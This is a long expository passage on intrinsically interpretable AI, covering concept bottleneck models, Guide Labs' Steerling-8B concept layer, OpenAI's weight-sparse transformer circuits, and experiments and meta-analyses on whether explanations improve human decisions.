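Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested a label-free model by shuffling the concept scores between training images, so that "has wings" might get its score from a photograph of a lorry. A model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, models with hard concepts fell to the chance level of 1 per cent. The label-free model got 65.3 per cent, about the same as with the real scores. This shows that its final layer can get nearly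 all its accuracy without the meanings the concept names suggest. Park had to switch off the model's quality filter for this test, because it would have rejected every shuffled concept, so the result doesn't mean that such models normally show users meaningless names.

Replacing the model's scores with values based on the true concepts lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 64.8 to 61.2 per cent after 50 replacements.

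Park's own design keeps hard concepts and recovers some accuracy by learning which ones occur together. If the model gives a bird equal odds of being a mostly black type or a mostly pale type, the chance of a black throat starts at 50 per cent, given that black birds have a black crown 90 per cent of the time and a black throat 90 per cent of the time, and that both figures are 10 per cent for pale birds. When the user confirms a black crown, the chance that the bird is the black type rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90 per cent, and the chance of a black throat rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent. Correcting one concept therefore also improves the model's estimates of others, without a hidden channel.

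This model identified 72.4 per cent of birds, compared with 67.3 per cent for an ordinary model with hard concepts. On CIFAR-100 it scored 65.5 per cent against 62.0, slightly better than the label-free model, and its accuracy there stayed at chance when Park shuffled the concepts. These encouraging results suggest that developers can recover some of the accuracy lost through rounding, but they still need concept labels. When Park removed most of the labels, the design did worse than the label-free model on CIFAR-100.

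The remaining accuracy gap between these models and opaque networks is harder to measure. Park's model scored 65.5 per cent on CIFAR-100 in one set-up and 40.0 per cent in another, so accuracies from different papers are a poor guide to which design is better. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that label-free models still tend to trail opaque networks in their developers' own comparisons. Park's experiments don't include ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection, and Davoodi and colleagues used only seven categories from it. In the most careful comparisons, which used bird images, models with a full set of concepts trailed opaque networks by roughly 2 to 7 points, and a single ProtoPNet on cropped photographs trailed by at most 3.5. The gap could be larger for images that people can't describe with a fixed list of features.

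### How much of the calculation is readable

In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, the readable layer has 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights. The Inception-v3 network underneath has more than 20 million, so by this crude count people can read about a thousandth of the model.

A user gains more than the count suggests, because she can often check a concept without knowing how the network found it. A radiologist, for example, can look for the bone spur herself. This makes the explanation useful even though the lower part of the model is opaque. It is much less useful if she can't see the feature, or if the system processes thousands of images with nobody checking.

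Koh and colleagues showed how the opaque part can go wrong by pasting each species of bird onto its own kind of background for training, then swapping the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63 per cent of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48 per cent. Concepts helped because many species share features such as a black wing, so the model saw each feature against many backgrounds. But about 7 per cent of the concept predictions, or roughly eight per bird, were wrong, compared with 3 per cent on normal photographs. The final layer included these errors when it added up the features to choose a species.

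Margeloiu and colleagues drew saliency maps to find out which parts of an image the model used to predict each concept. The map for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and three methods failed to highlight the leg for leg colour. The model may have inferred leg colour from the rest of the bird, which would often work because species have typical combinations of features. Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that the maps may instead have been wrong. A hospital that wanted to know why the network reported a bone spur would have to use the same post hoc methods that the bottleneck was supposed to replace.

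## Language models trained to be interpretable

People can list the features that distinguish the 200 species a bird classifier chooses among, but nobody can list in advance every concept a language model will need, because it has to continue any text. Two groups have still trained language models that people can partly read. Guide Labs, a San Francisco startup, gave a fairly large model a layer of named concepts. OpenAI researchers trained small models with so few connections that a person can trace some of their calculations from start to finish.

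Both groups changed parts of the same process. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention copies information from some tokens to others, and a set of neurons then transforms the result. The last layer's list is called the hidden state. The model has a separate list of weights for each token in its vocabulary. To score a possible next token, it multiplies each number in the hidden state by the matching weight for that token and adds the products. If the hidden state is (4, 3) and the weights for "risk" are (1, 2), then "risk" scores 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 10. The model converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token.

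### Five kinds of design

Anthropic made an early attempt to train more interpretable language models in 2022 with softmax linear units, which change the function each neuron applies to its inputs. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), the change increased the share of neurons that respond to a single understandable concept, and the models predicted text as well as before. Anyone interpreting such a model still has to work out how its neurons combine.

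Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, sort the designs into five groups.

| Group | What the developer does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Builds the model from functions that people can inspect | Less expressive and slower to train |
| Concept alignment | Ties internal values to named concepts | Needs labels, or limits what the model can represent |
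| Representational decomposability | Keeps different factors in separate parts of the representation | Hard to enforce without a lot of supervision |
| Explicit modularization | Sends each input to a few specialised modules | Routing makes training harder |
| Latent sparsity induction | Trains the network to use few connections or neurons | Can make training harder and the model weaker |

The additive models used for tables belong to the first group, as do Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which every connection has a curve that people can plot. As Kolmogorov–Arnold networks grow, they tend to become slow, unstable and less accurate than ordinary networks. Guide Labs' model fits the second group, and OpenAI's models fit the fifth.

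Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) put a concept bottleneck in a language model before Guide Labs did. The models in their paper, *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, classified text about as well as ordinary ones, and sometimes better. To generate text, their design also needed a second pathway with no named concepts. They trained this pathway to contain as little information about the named concepts as possible, so that it could not replace them.

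### Guide Labs' five conditions

Julius Adebayo, who runs Guide Labs, led the 2018 study in which some saliency maps hardly changed after researchers scrambled the network. His company concluded that developers should train a model to support its own explanations. It released Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, in February 2026. The technical report, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, calls a model inherently interpretable if its training ensures five things:

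1. **Nativeness:** whatever the explanation refers to takes part in computing the output.
2. **Agreement:** the explanation predicts how much a score will change after an edit, to within a stated tolerance.
3. **Validity:** training has prepared the model for that kind of edit.
4. **Interpretation:** the descriptions that people read are accurate.
5. **Coverage:** the parts that the explanation describes account for at least a stated share of the output, and the developer reports the rest.

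A surrogate model fails the first condition because the original model never uses it. A concept value with leakage fails the fourth condition, even if it correctly predicts the effect of every edit.

Steerling generates text in an unusual way because of the third condition. Most language models add one token at a time from left to right. Steerling starts with a block of 64 masked positions and fills them in over several steps, in any order. It was trained to do this on text in which a mask symbol had replaced many of the tokens, so it treats the mask as missing information. A user can therefore test whether a word in her prompt mattered by replacing it with the mask. Ordinary language models have no such symbol, so deleting or blanking a word may change their output for reasons unrelated to the word's importance.

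The definition lets the developer choose the tolerance and the required share, so two models that meet it could differ greatly in how much they explain. Guide Labs says the definition covers particular questions about a model and doesn't guarantee that people can understand every neuron.

### Splitting one score

Steerling has 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 discovered ones, which have no labels and take shape during training. Each concept has a direction, a list of numbers as long as the hidden state. Two small networks read the hidden state and estimate how active each concept is, from 0 to 1. The model multiplies every direction by its activation and adds up the results. The residual is whatever part of the hidden state the concepts fail to reproduce:

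hidden state = named concepts + discovered concepts + residual

The model's last step only multiplies and adds, so every token's score splits in the same way. Suppose someone asks whether to put all her savings into one stock, and the model scores the word "risk" with the numbers above.

| Part | Activation × direction | Contribution to "risk" |
|---|---|---|
| "Investing" (named) | 0.4 × (1, 0) = (0.4, 0) | 0.4 |
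| "Danger" (named) | 0.8 × (0, 0.5) = (0, 0.4) | 0.8 |
| A discovered concept | 0.8 × (4, 2.75) = (3.2, 2.2) | 7.6 |
| Residual | (0.4, 0.4) | 1.2 |
| Total | (4, 3) | 10 |

If a user sets "danger" to zero at this point, the score for "risk" falls to exactly 9.2. If the only other candidate is "reward", with a score of 9.5 that "danger" doesn't affect, the probability of "risk" drops from 62 to 43 per cent and "reward" becomes the more likely word. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts contribute to any one token.

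Any network's hidden state can be written exactly as a sum of concepts and a residual, even if an analyst chooses the concept directions at random, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts miss. Guide Labs accepts that the split would be exact but explain little in practice if the model relied mostly on the residual. During training it therefore randomly blanks out some of the residual and penalises overlap between the named and discovered concepts.

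The split also covers only the end of the calculation. The concept layer holds about 4 per cent of Steerling's weights. The 32 ordinary layers beneath it compute the activation of 0.8 for "danger", and they are as opaque as the image network in a concept bottleneck model that classifies birds.

Steerling offers two other kinds of explanation, and both are weaker. It uses Integrated Gradients, with the mask as the baseline, to show which words of a prompt mattered. The mask is a better baseline than a blank input, but Bilodeau and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing, and a trained baseline may not fix that. Masking a word and running the model again is a more direct test. Steerling also retrieves training passages that resemble its answer. Guide Labs acknowledges that resemblance doesn't show that a passage caused the answer. A different model encoded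 the stored passages, and a small network translates between the two models, so the retrieval doesn't directly measure similarity in Steerling's own representations.

### The concept library

No existing list of concepts was broad enough for a language model, so Guide Labs built one. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages and had a language model tag each passage with short phrases, which produced about 14 million different tags. It grouped similar tags, discarded the incoherent groups, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. Most of the concepts are topics, and 38 per cent of them are in science and mathematics, while a few describe tone. A smaller model then labelled the whole training collection, about 11 billion passages.

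The labels record that a concept appears somewhere in a passage, but not where. Steerling estimates a probability for each token, and training compares the label with the chance that at least one token expresses the concept:

chance for the passage = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ)

With three tokens at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 93 per cent. One token with a high probability is enough to make the overall chance high, so the model can learn for itself which words express "danger".

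A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless group of tags. To check for this, Guide Labs showed nine people the words that were unusually common in passages with each of 100 concept labels. They recognised a concept in 55 per cent of their responses, were unsure in 27 per cent and found the words incoherent in 17 per cent. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 concepts on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing who had written them. The library's names averaged 3.98, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

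This is decent evidence that the library's names suit the texts they came from. But the raters judged words from labelled text, not what the trained model does with a concept. To test that, Guide Labs took the words that each concept's direction promotes most and had a language model rate how well they matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means the words partly represent the concept and 4 means they mostly do. The rater was the same Mistral model that had named the concepts, so its ratings may be too high.

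Neither test rules out leakage. An activation of 0.8 for "danger" could carry more information than its name describes, as the bird concepts did. Guide Labs tried to discourage this by often giving the last layer the true labels instead of the predicted ones. It phased that out in the final stage of training, because a model in use has no true labels. None of its four main interpretability measures tests for leakage directly.

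### How much the named concepts explain

In the worked example, the concepts supply 8.8 of the 10 points, which is close to Steerling's measured average. Guide Labs found that, on held-out text, 87.6 per cent of the total size of the contributions came from concepts and the rest from the residual. But this figure combines named and discovered concepts, and in the example the named ones supply only 1.2 points.

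An outside test suggests that the real model is similar. Morishige (2026), in *Can You See What's Inside?*, ran Steerling on the sentence "Python is a popular programming language". Named concepts accounted for 7 to 18 per cent at each token, and discovered concepts for most of the rest. The most active concept for "popular" was about fame, which makes sense, while the one for "Python" was about data types in code, a looser fit. These figures are only a rough guide, because the test used one short sentence and Morishige may not have calculated the shares in the same way as Guide Labs.

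Guide Labs' own example supports the same conclusion. For an answer about investing all one's savings in one stock, the leading named concepts are "Risk and Danger" at 0.017 and "Investing and Capital Markets" at 0.011. If these numbers are shares of the score, the five concepts listed account for about 5 per cent of it.

Most of the prediction therefore seems to depend on concepts that nobody has named. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50. Researchers can name the others only after training, for instance by looking at the words they promote. Although the concepts are built in, these post hoc names would carry the same risks as labels for the features of a sparse autoencoder.

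A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, compares the concept layer to a sparse autoencoder and raises the concern that training on concept labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts don't affect its decisions. The named concepts do affect them, because they are terms in the sum that produces each score. The stronger objections are that the effect seems small and that the activations may carry more information than their names describe.

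The residual is also a compromise, because *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) had described a design in which every prediction had to pass through concepts. Guide Labs later trained smaller models with and without a residual, and those without one did clearly worse. On HellaSwag, a test that involves choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, they got about 31 per cent right, against 36 per cent with a residual. Yet Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several tasks. Perhaps the residual matters more during training than afterwards.

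### Changing what the model writes about

Users can also steer Steerling by adding a concept's direction to the hidden state as the model writes. When Morishige gave it the start of a sentence about renting an apartment, it continued without steering by giving advice about location and schools. With the concept for landlord and tenant law strengthened, it wrote about unpaid rent and eviction, and at higher settings its output degenerated into repetition.

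Steering didn't work well at first. In Guide Labs' tests, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered toward them. Training had not included such edits, so they failed the company's own validity condition. After further training that included them, a combined score for fluency and the presence of the concept rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Describing the concept in the prompt worked about as well for producing text on a chosen topic, scoring 1.16 on the earlier version of the model. Steering might be more useful for suppressing a topic that a prompt keeps bringing up.

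### What the concept layer costs

Guide Labs trained families of small models with and without the concept layer, using the same data, to measure how much the layer reduced performance. The models with the layer predicted text slightly less well for the same amount of computing, but they improved at least as fast as the others as computing increased. The company describes this loss as small and fixed. In these experiments it may have shrunk as the models grew, because every model carried the same library, whatever its size. The concept layer made up about 89 per cent of the smallest model and makes up only 4 per cent of Steerling.

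Steerling used 7.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations in training, roughly 250 times as many as the largest of the small models in those experiments, which used about 3 × 10²⁰. A curve fitted to the small models predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling, which was slightly optimistic but fairly close to the actual 2.72. This result is weaker evidence about how much the concept layer hurts performance at this size. Measuring that would require an ordinary model trained on the same data with the same amount of computation.

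The larger models also did better on the company's measures of interpretability. For example, they recognised named concepts more accurately and sent more of each prediction through the concept layer. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that bigger models were better at detecting concepts and keeping the named and discovered ones apart, while more training text brought the concepts' meanings closer to their labels. These results are encouraging for the concept layer, but they don't show that the layers beneath it become easier to interpret.

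Steerling averages 51.6 per cent on seven standard tests. Six open models of similar size average 57.8 per cent, and the best of them, OLMo 2, scores 67.3 per cent. Guide Labs says these six models used 2 to 16 times as much computing as Steerling.

Steerling beats two of the older models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek 7B. Its lead comes from one test of school mathematics, on which it scores 44 per cent and they score 13 and 17. Without that test, both score higher than Steerling. Guide Labs had added more mathematics to the last stage of training after noticing that the model was weak at it. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the concept layer with differences in data and computing. It still shows that an 8-billion-weight model with a concept layer can be roughly as capable as ordinary open models from a few years earlier.

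### Training with almost no connections

The OpenAI researchers wanted people to be able to read the layers that Guide Labs left opaque. One suspected reason neurons are hard to read is superposition, in which features share neurons. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent it by making connections scarce. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. They started with dense tables and gradually removed more connections. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

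A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few others, so the model cannot easily spread one concept over many neurons. The researchers trained the models on Python code and then gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark.

For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do the job alone. They froze parts of the network at their average values, so that they no longer responded to the input, and kept as few of the rest as they could while holding the error at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, the model did much worse at the task, so the circuit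 was necessary as well as sufficient.

The OpenAI circuits had to work alone and also be necessary, which is a stricter test than whether a description sounds right. Passing it doesn't guarantee that a circuit is the only good explanation, but the rival circuits that Méloux and colleagues found only had to work alone.

### How a model closes a quotation

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. It starts with two neurons in the first layer. One, a quote detector, is positive for both single and double opening marks. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

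An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to decide where to look and the second to decide what to copy. Suppose a line of code has four tokens so far, one of them an opening double quote. The detector's value is 5 at the quote and 0 at the other three. Attention turns these values into shares:

share for the quote = e⁵/(e⁵ + 3) = 0.98

If the second neuron has a value of +1 for an opening double quote, the head passes on about +0.98, which favours a closing double quote. For an opening single quote, the value would be −1 and the head would pass on −0.98. The circuit contains every step from the opening mark to the answer, and explaining those steps doesn't require a separate model.

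The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore hope people could find such circuits just by following connections, without choosing a task first. But the researchers found that only some of the parts kept the same meaning across all kinds of code. A neuron that detects quotation marks in this task may do something else in another program.

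### A failure that the circuit predicted

A second circuit determines whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. A list inside another list needs two. The model detects each opening bracket, and an attention head averages the detections over all the tokens so far. A second attention head compares the average with a threshold, and if the average is high enough, the model closes two brackets.

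Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the program has 10 tokens so far. One opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the model gets both cases right. But the average also depends on the program's length. If the nested list is longer and the program has 20 tokens, two brackets give an average of only 0.1, and the model would probably mistake the nested list for a simple one.

Gao and colleagues tested this prediction and found that the complete model did fail on longer lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is some of the best evidence for any method in this field, because the researchers had not planted the fault and had used the circuit to predict what kind of input would cause it. The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested on ordinary models did not help to predict natural faults.

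The success is still small. The researchers worked out three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The third tracks whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text. The researchers also simplified some circuits by removing or merging parts that seemed redundant. At a day per circuit, people could never cover everything that even a modest language model does.

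### Why OpenAI's method is expensive

A model with most of its weights set to zero still takes a lot of computation to run, because ordinary chips get their speed from multiplying whole tables of numbers at once and save little time when the zeros are scattered. If 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights needs tables with room for 10 billion. The training method also calculates an update for every weight, including those it will set back to zero.

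Gao and colleagues call their models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely ever to match the best systems. For a model of a given size, removing more connections made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Enlarging the weight matrices without adding nonzero weights improved both, so more computing can recover some of the lost ability. The researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

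They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations before each attention step and each set of neurons. Training rewarded the pair for matching the dense model's answer even when the calculation started in one model and finished in the other. If this works, people could study the sparse model in place of the dense one.

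The results are preliminary, and bridges raise the question of faithfulness again. The sparse model is a kind of surrogate, although it must match the dense model at many points inside the calculation, not just in its output. The dense model may still use information that the bridges fail to translate. Each bridge also resembles a sparse autoencoder, so developers would need to test it for the same faults.

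### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim later investigated whether people can understand a sparse model without choosing tasks for it. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "a letter straight after a quotation mark". One weight in a model trained on children's stories affected words like "called" and "shouted".

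To test a rule, they switched the weight off except where the rule applied. If removing the weight everywhere raises the model's error by 0.004, and restoring it only where the rule applies cuts that increase to 0.001, the rule has recovered three quarters of the effect, the minimum needed to pass. Restoring the weight everywhere else must recover no more than a quarter, and the rule may apply to at most half of all tokens. These limits prevent a vague rule such as "any word" from passing.

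About 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a rule that reliably passed when tested on new text. The fairest comparison is between two models of the same design that Drori trained on stories in 2026. In the sparse model, 9.6 per cent of the weights had such a rule, compared with 1.5 per cent in the dense model. In Pythia-70m, an older dense model, the figure was 0.4 per cent.

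Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the working weights in these models still have no short rule that holds up. Some of these weights hardly affect the output, so there may be little to explain. About a quarter of the weights that mattered most in the sparse models had a rule that held up. Even a good rule describes only when a weight matters, so a reader would still have to find out what the weight contributes in those cases.

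Drori also tried to limit how much ability a model loses when it is made sparse. Drori's model keeps a sparse core but uses an ordinary dense table for the final step, which scores tokens, and it lost less ability than a fully sparse model. This design is nearly the reverse of Steerling's, in which the final step is the part people can read. Barez and colleagues list other methods that make a network's features or attention sparse instead of its weights.

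### Two different costs

Guide Labs found a small penalty for interpretability and OpenAI a large one because they made different parts of their models interpretable. Steerling's designers left the ordinary layers unrestricted and required only that the result be divided into concepts at the end. More than 100,000 discovered concepts and a residual give the model ample room to represent whatever the named concepts leave out. OpenAI's researchers restricted every calculation in the model, which left no unrestricted part to handle what could not be made interpretable.

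The explanations therefore show different things. If Steerling tells an investor to diversify, she can see how much "danger" raised the score of the word "risk", but not how the model recognised the danger in her question. In the bracket circuit, a researcher can follow the recognition itself and find the mistake in it. But nobody has done this for a question about savings, and a circuit for that might be far too large to read.

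Guide Labs' conditions are useful for comparing the OpenAI circuits with Steerling. Both approaches explain a model through parts that it actually uses. The circuits cover nearly all of the calculation for a narrow task, while Steerling's named concepts seem to cover a small share of the calculation for almost any text. Steerling has an advantage on the third condition because its training included masked words and, later, edits to concepts, whereas freezing most of a sparse network puts it in a state that never occurred in training.

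Neither approach has produced a model nearly as capable as the strongest systems of late 2026. In August 2026 Steerling-8B was still the largest model in Guide Labs' published results. Even after its final stage of pretraining, it solved 8.5 per cent of the problems on one standard test of writing short Python programs and 11 per cent on another, while the strongest systems solve almost all of them. It can read 4,096 tokens at once, and Morishige notes that leading models can read more than 128,000. OpenAI's sparse models are much weaker still, and their published circuits deal with choices such as which quotation mark to use.

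Guide Labs argues that its results make an interpretable frontier model feasible, and its design would probably be the easier of the two to scale up. The length of the explanation may be a harder problem. Leading systems often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. With up to 160 concepts per token, a 1,000-token answer from Steerling could come with 160,000 contributions. The company shortens this list by adding up the contributions over whole passages, but how one sentence leads to the next still depends on the layers that nobody can read.

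## Experiments on whether explanations help people

An explanation can match a model's calculation exactly without helping its reader decide when to believe the model, so researchers have to test explanations on people. Fewer than 1 per cent of papers on explainable AI check with people whether the explanations work, according to a paper cited in *Raising the Stakes* (2025).

Most experiments compare people who see explanations with people who don't, as DARPA planned to do. Researchers randomly assign people to the two groups and give both the same recommendations from an AI system. Some add a group that works without AI, to measure how much the recommendations alone help. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared all three groups on a task with two possible answers. The recommendations tended to improve people's decisions, but adding explanations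 did not improve them further.

### What researchers measure

Researchers can test each stage of the DARPA psychology team's account, from users' satisfaction and mental models to their task performance and appropriate trust. Satisfaction is the easiest to measure, because people can rate how clear or useful an explanation was. Appropriate trust is harder to measure, because researchers have to count separately how often people follow the system when it is right and when it is wrong.

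Suppose a system labels 100 X-rays as healthy or diseased and gets 80 right. Doctors without explanations accept 72 of the 80 correct labels and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong label gives the right answer, so they get 72 + 8 = 80 right. Doctors with explanations accept 78 of the correct labels and 18 of the wrong ones, so they get 78 + 2 = 80 right. They agree with the system in 96 cases instead of 84, and may well report more trust and satisfaction, but they make as many mistakes as the doctors without explanations.

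This problem can't be detected from ratings, which make up some of the DARPA programme's evidence. *Advisable Learning for Self Driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation to Action Rules* (2020) describes a later version of Berkeley's driving network. The network writes a sentence about the scene, converts it into a command such as "the car is stopped", and uses the command to plan the car's path, so the words are part of the calculation. In a simulator, the car failed to stop for a red light in heavy rain and for a stop sign. It failed less often when someone told it that the light was red or that there was a stop sign.

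Twenty judges then rated their trust in the car from 1 to 5. Seeing its explanations raised their ratings slightly, and seeing it accept advice raised them more. The increase from advice may be reasonable, because advice did improve the driving. The increase from explanations is harder to justify, because showing them to a judge did not make the car more likely to stop.

### Two DARPA teams' experiments

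The DARPA programme's studies had about 12,700 participants in total. One of the more informative studies came from Oregon State. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues recruited 124 students who had never taken an AI course to study a program playing a simple war game. The program controls a tank in the middle of a map and must attack something in one of the four quarters. Separate networks predict six kinds of future reward, such as points for destroying an enemy fort or penalties for damaging a friendly one. The program adds up the predictions for each possible attack and chooses the attack with the highest total.

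One explanation showed these predictions as bars. If attacking a fort has a bar of +120 for damage to enemies and one of −30 for harm to friends, its total is 90, so the program chooses it over an attack with a total of 70. The bars show the numbers that the program adds up, so they explain its final step faithfully, but the networks that produce those numbers are opaque. The other explanation was a set of saliency maps, which the researchers made by altering objects on the map, such as by removing a tank, and recording how much each prediction changed.

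Some students saw the bars, some the maps, some both and some neither. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted the attack before seeing it or any explanation. At the end, they described how the program made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions. Only the students who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than those who saw neither.

Their predictions were no more reliable, however. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved with practice. On three decisions, the students with both explanations were the least accurate and those with neither were the most accurate. Students with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Students without explanations could use simple rules, such as that the tank attacks the weakest enemy, which were enough to predict some decisions.

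The bars did help some students find a fault. As a side effect of its training, the program predicted penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight students noticed this, all of whom had seen the bars, but a developer would value the discovery more than a slightly better average score.

The UT Dallas team studied first impressions using its system for recognising activities in cooking videos. People used the system to check whether cooks were following kitchen rules. Those who saw it succeed early relied on it too much and made more errors than those who saw it fail early, who underestimated it. A demonstration that starts with a system's best cases may therefore do harm even if every explanation in it is correct.

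### The house-price experiments

The most direct test of readable models is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, meaning they recorded them before collecting the data. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model.

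Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same predicted price. Only the presentation of the model varied. The model used two of the facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, for some people and all eight for others. Some people saw its weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only its predictions. In the first two experiments, a fifth group had no model.

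The first experiment had 1,250 participants. After practising on ten apartments, they guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve more, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers calculated two distances:

error in predicting the model = |model's prediction − participant's guess of it|

distance from the model's advice = |model's prediction − participant's own estimate|

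People who saw the two-fact model's weights were the best at predicting its output. But they followed that output no more closely than other people followed the output of the eight-fact model, whose weights were hidden. The experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so a large effect is unlikely. Following the model more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than the people using it.

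The last two apartments were meant to make the model err. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom whatever the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it valued this apartment at $700,000 more than the same one with a single bathroom. Participants could see the number of bedrooms and bathrooms and correct the estimate, but those who saw the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated price than those who didn't. For the other apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, participants with no model made the best estimates and those who saw the weights made the worst.

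The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, in case New York prices had confused participants. The results were nearly the same.

In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and revised their estimates afterwards. This let the researchers calculate how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

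Someone who moves from $800,000 to $1 million after seeing a prediction of $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. The simple, visible model again had no more influence than the hidden model that used eight facts. Relabelling the hidden model as a human expert made no difference either. But this time, people who saw the model's weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes than people who didn't.

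The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested a possible reason. Participants no longer made a first estimate, and half of them saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who got no warning, those who saw the weights stayed closer to the bad predictions, as before. The difference was not significant among people who got the warning. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, in which people busy reading the weights fail to notice that the apartment is odd. People in the first two experiments might also have been influenced by their own accurate guesses of the model's inflated price, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the effect returned in the fourth experiment without the guessing step.

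### What readable models are still good for

Rudin argues that a judge can combine her own knowledge with a readable score more easily than with an opaque one. These experiments come close to testing that claim. The two-fact model ignored the number of bedrooms, which participants could have used to correct it, but seeing the weights made them use that information less. A court that adopts a points score would therefore have to test whether its judges catch the score's mistakes.

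Rudin's side can reply that the weights were very useful to the researchers. They designed the apartment with three bathrooms after noticing the large weight on bathrooms, and they write that finding such cases would have been harder with an opaque model. A developer could find such cases in the same way and correct the model before releasing it. The readable model also did no harm on ordinary apartments when it used only two facts. And a refused borrower who wants to challenge a decision needs to see the calculation, whether or not it helps the loan officer. The experiments also don't favour post hoc explanations, which they didn't test.

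These are good replies, but they mostly concern how readable models help people who check models, rather than people who use them to make decisions. For decision makers, presentation seems to matter a great deal. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own estimate first, hiding the weights until someone asks for them, and training a second model to flag unusual cases. The third may be difficult, since the researchers knew which apartments were odd in the fourth experiment only because they had made them up.

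### Combining the experiments

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments, usually measuring effects in standard deviations. If people get 70 per cent of decisions right on average, and the standard deviation between people is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.1 raises the average to 71 per cent.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found only nine suitable articles. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) used 27 articles, and the experiments it used to compare explained recommendations with unexplained ones had 7,706 participants. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is broader, covering 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and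 Malone, 2026) repeated that work for generative AI, such as chatbots, using AI agents to find and read 420 papers.

| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | AI with explanations against AI without | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Haag, 2026 | AI with explanations against AI without | 0.09 |
| Haag, 2026 | AI with explanations against no AI | 0.52 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People with AI against people alone | 0.64 |
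| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | People with AI against people alone | 0.53 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.35 |

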